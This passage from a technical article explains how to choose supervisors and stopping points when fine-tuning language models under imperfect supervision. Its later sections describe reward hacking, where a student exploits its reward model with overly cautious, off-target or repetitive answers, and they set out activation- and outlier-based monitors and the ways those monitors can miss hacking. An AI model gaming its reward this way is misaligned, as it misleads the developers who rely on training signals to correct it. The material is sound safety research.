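The last term is twice the average product of the two errors. If the errors are unrelated, this term is zero and the measured distance is the student's true error plus a constant, so both are lowest at the same checkpoint.

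The two-component example shows the difference. Suppose the second supervisor is exactly as inaccurate as the first, but its error of 0.3 is on some other component:

| Training time | Student's true squared error | Distance from first supervisor's labels | Distance from second supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.224 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.104 |
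| 500 | 0.089 | Almost 0 | 0.179 |

The student's distance from the first supervisor's labels keeps falling for as long as it trains, but its distance from the second supervisor's labels is smallest at *t* = 5, the correct stopping point. The second supervisor doesn't have to be more accurate than the first, but its errors must be unrelated to those the student is learning. If it shares half of the first supervisor's error, the student's distance from its labels keeps falling until the student has copied that half, at about *t* = 69. The student's squared error is then 0.0225, which is lower than the first supervisor's but far higher than the lowest achievable.

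Supervisors with unrelated errors may be hard to find. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models still shared some errors when they were pretrained separately, and models that learn from the same people's judgements may share more.

### The student's answers before fine-tuning

A pretrained student can often answer some of the questions before seeing any of the supervisor's labels. The developer could in effect use the original student as a second supervisor, by recording its most confident answers and stopping when fine-tuning starts to reverse them.

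If 95% of those confident answers are right and the mistakes are random, the developer would need only about 23% more questions than with true answers, by the earlier formula for random errors. But the fine-tuned student comes from the same model that gave those answers, so it is likely to keep some of the same mistakes, and the comparison would then score it higher for keeping them. The questions that model answers confidently also tend to be easy, so the supervisor may have made few errors on them for the student to copy.

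The method is least reliable when the supervisor's mistakes are common in the pretraining text. If the student is already confident in a popular misconception that human supervisors share, fine-tuning won't reverse its answer, and the developer will see no warning.

### Comparing internal representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict how much a student will lose from weak supervision by comparing its representations with its supervisor's. The prediction requires no labels for the task. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input, and their theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function of those numbers.

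For each model, they take the inner product between the representations of every pair of training examples and put the results in a matrix *K*. With *n* examples and regularization of strength *β*, they calculate

$$P = \frac{K}{n}\left(\frac{K}{n} + \beta I\right)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying a set of labels by *P* keeps a fraction *k*/(*k* + *β*) of a component of strength *k*, as a ridge penalty does. In practice, the researchers first discard the weaker parts of the representations.

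If *y* is the list of true labels, the supervisor learns roughly *P*<sub>w</sub>*y* and misses (*I* − *P*<sub>w</sub>)*y*. The student reproduces the part of this error that it can represent, *P*<sub>s</sub>(*I* − *P*<sub>w</sub>)*y*. The mean square of that part over the examples approximates the gap between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. Since *y* is unknown, Xue and colleagues instead use the largest factor by which *P*<sub>s</sub>(*I* − *P*<sub>w</sub>) could stretch any set of labels. A high value means the student can represent some pattern that the supervisor misses almost entirely.

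They tested this number by holding the student fixed and changing the supervisor:

| Task | Student | Supervisors | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules (3 datasets) | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Final layer |
| Ethical judgements (2 datasets) | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | Final layer |
| Science questions, reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

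In all three settings, supervisors with a higher value of the new number tended to produce students with more errors. The number also reflected differences between supervisors that size alone did not. In the molecule experiments, some smaller supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because the smaller ones had more pretraining. The new number also predicted the student's error well among language models below a certain width, where size predicted it poorly.

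These experiments compare supervisors, not checkpoints from one run. Xue and colleagues include the effect of early stopping in *β*, which they treat as an adjustable setting. A developer could lower *β* to represent longer training, but the number would only stay the same or rise, so it would never be a reason to train longer. It measures what the student loses because of the supervisor's errors and leaves out how much of the truth the student has yet to learn, so it is better suited to choosing a supervisor than a stopping time.

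Disagreement between the student and its supervisor is a simpler signal with the same limitation. According to Xue and colleagues, Charikar and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student's gain over its supervisor correlates with how much the two disagree, assuming that the student has good representations. That result compares fine-tuned models, but during training, a student that has learned very little also disagrees with its supervisor. In the table of training times above, the distance from the first supervisor's labels is greatest at *t* = 1, when the student is still worse than the supervisor.

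### Detecting reward hacking from activations

When a student optimizes against a reward model, developers can look for signs that it has begun to produce a different kind of response. Huang and colleagues found such a sign in the activations of Llama 3 8B. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They averaged the last layer's activations over each response and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The mean similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting responses, 0.75 between two normal ones and only 0.45 between one of each.

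The difference suggests that a detector is possible, but these averages don't show how many individual responses it would classify correctly. Someone also has to recognize the exploit before they can supply examples, and a new exploit might look different. Huang and colleagues also found that the same response produced clearly different activations at checkpoints from steps 60, 120, 180 and 240, so a detector built early in a run might need updating later.

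Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, don't need examples of exploits. They train a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, 128 in their best setting. The training objective rewards keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes keeping anything else. In the resulting space, responses that exploit the reward usually lie far from those the student gave before reinforcement learning.

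Their cluster separation index measures this shift:

1. Group the student's current responses into clusters.
2. For each cluster *i*, find the distance *d<sub>i</sub>* from its centre to the nearest response by the original student.
3. Multiply that distance by the number of responses in the cluster, |*C<sub>i</sub>*|, and add up the results.

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

Suppose 90 responses form a cluster 0.1 from the nearest original response, and 10 form another at a distance of 5. The index is 9 + 50 = 59. If 50 responses move from the near cluster to the distant one, the index rises to 4 + 300 = 304.

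With an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on a set of helpfulness prompts and then stayed high. Sudden jumps also coincided with the appearance of outlying responses on 16 sets of prompts. This is weak evidence on its own, because the index measures outlying responses. The important link is between outliers and hacking, and the evidence for it is mainly plots in which GPT-4 had marked responses as hacked if they were overly cautious, off-target or repetitive. The paper's gold-reward curves come from separate runs, so they don't show whether the index jumps before or after the gold reward peaks.

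The proposed stopping rule compares each change in the index with the average of all earlier changes and stops training when the ratio exceeds 10. If the index has changed by an average of 2 between evaluations, a change of more than 20 ends training. The rule could miss a gradual decline, because if the index rises by the same amount every time, the ratio is always 1, however far the student has moved.

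In 2025, Miao and colleagues replaced the index with the share of responses that are outliers. They measure how far each response is from the average original response, allowing for how much the original responses vary in each direction. They set the cut-off for outliers so that only 1% of the original responses should lie beyond it if those responses follow a bell-shaped distribution. For all four language models tested with ordinary reward models, the share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. Straight-line distance and cosines were much worse at separating hacked responses from normal ones.

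Both measures work only in the compressed space of this special reward model. In an ordinary reward model's space, outliers didn't reliably indicate hacking. A developer can still train the special model only as a monitor while the student optimizes against a different reward model, as in the run that produced the jump at steps 600 to 700. This monitoring requires an extra reward model and a fresh set of responses at every check.

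The measures also assume that good responses stay close to the original ones, so a real improvement of an unfamiliar kind could trigger a false alarm. They could also miss real problems, because the special model learns what matters from human preferences. If people consistently prefer a certain kind of bad answer, the compressed space may represent it as good, and the measures may not flag a student that gives more of those answers.

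Training can also penalize distance from the original responses, which may make the stopping time less important. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 compared responses from a student trained with this penalty to those from a student trained with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the first student's responses in 57% of comparisons and the second's in 13%. The gap was smaller on harmlessness prompts, at 30% to 24%.

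### Stopping when an outside evaluation declines

A more direct approach is to test the student regularly with an evaluation that isn't used in its reward. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run when the score on such an evaluation drops twice in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared hardware, where ending a bad run frees computing power for the others.

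They tested it in a simulation of 200 jobs, about 80% of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 60% of those reinforcement-learning runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising apart from random noise. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were really bad, and recall is the share of bad runs that the rule stopped:

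| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive drops in the evaluation | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| 65% of planned training completed | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The false-alarm rates look slightly too low because the calculation seems to include simpler jobs that were never at risk. The last rule stops every reinforcement-learning run, including all the healthy ones, yet its rate is only 64.5%. If only healthy reinforcement-learning runs were counted, the first rule's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

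A more serious limitation is that the researchers built the bad runs to peak and then decline, the pattern the rule is designed to detect. They also made the training loss level off at about the same point in good and bad runs, so a rule based on the loss was unlikely to distinguish them. Real scores can drop twice and then recover. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to apply the rule to records of real training runs.

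The simulation is more informative about how noise affects the rule. With a standard error of 0.01 in each evaluation score, precision and recall were both 100%. With 0.05 they were 91% and 89%, and with 0.12 they fell to 81% and 70%. For a student that is 80% accurate, a standard error of 0.05 corresponds to a test of 64 questions, and 0.01 to one of 1,600. Since the scores in bad runs eventually fell by 0.10 to 0.30, a fairly small test could detect most of those runs. Detecting smaller declines would require larger tests, as in the comparison of two checkpoints.

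Frequent evaluation also helps, mostly by saving computation. The rule kept the best checkpoint evaluated so far, so training past the peak didn't harm the student that the developer would use. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of training, about 10% with one after every 15%, and less than 1% with one after every 30%.

All of this depends on an evaluation that doesn't share the reward model's errors. In the earlier example, padded answers have a true value of −1. An evaluator that gives them 0 scores them too high, but its average score still peaks at the right penalty strength, 1/3, and falls as the student pads more. If an evaluator gives them 1, the same as good answers, its average score rises from 0.30 to almost 1.00 as the student's output becomes almost entirely padding, so a rule that waits for two drops would never stop the run.
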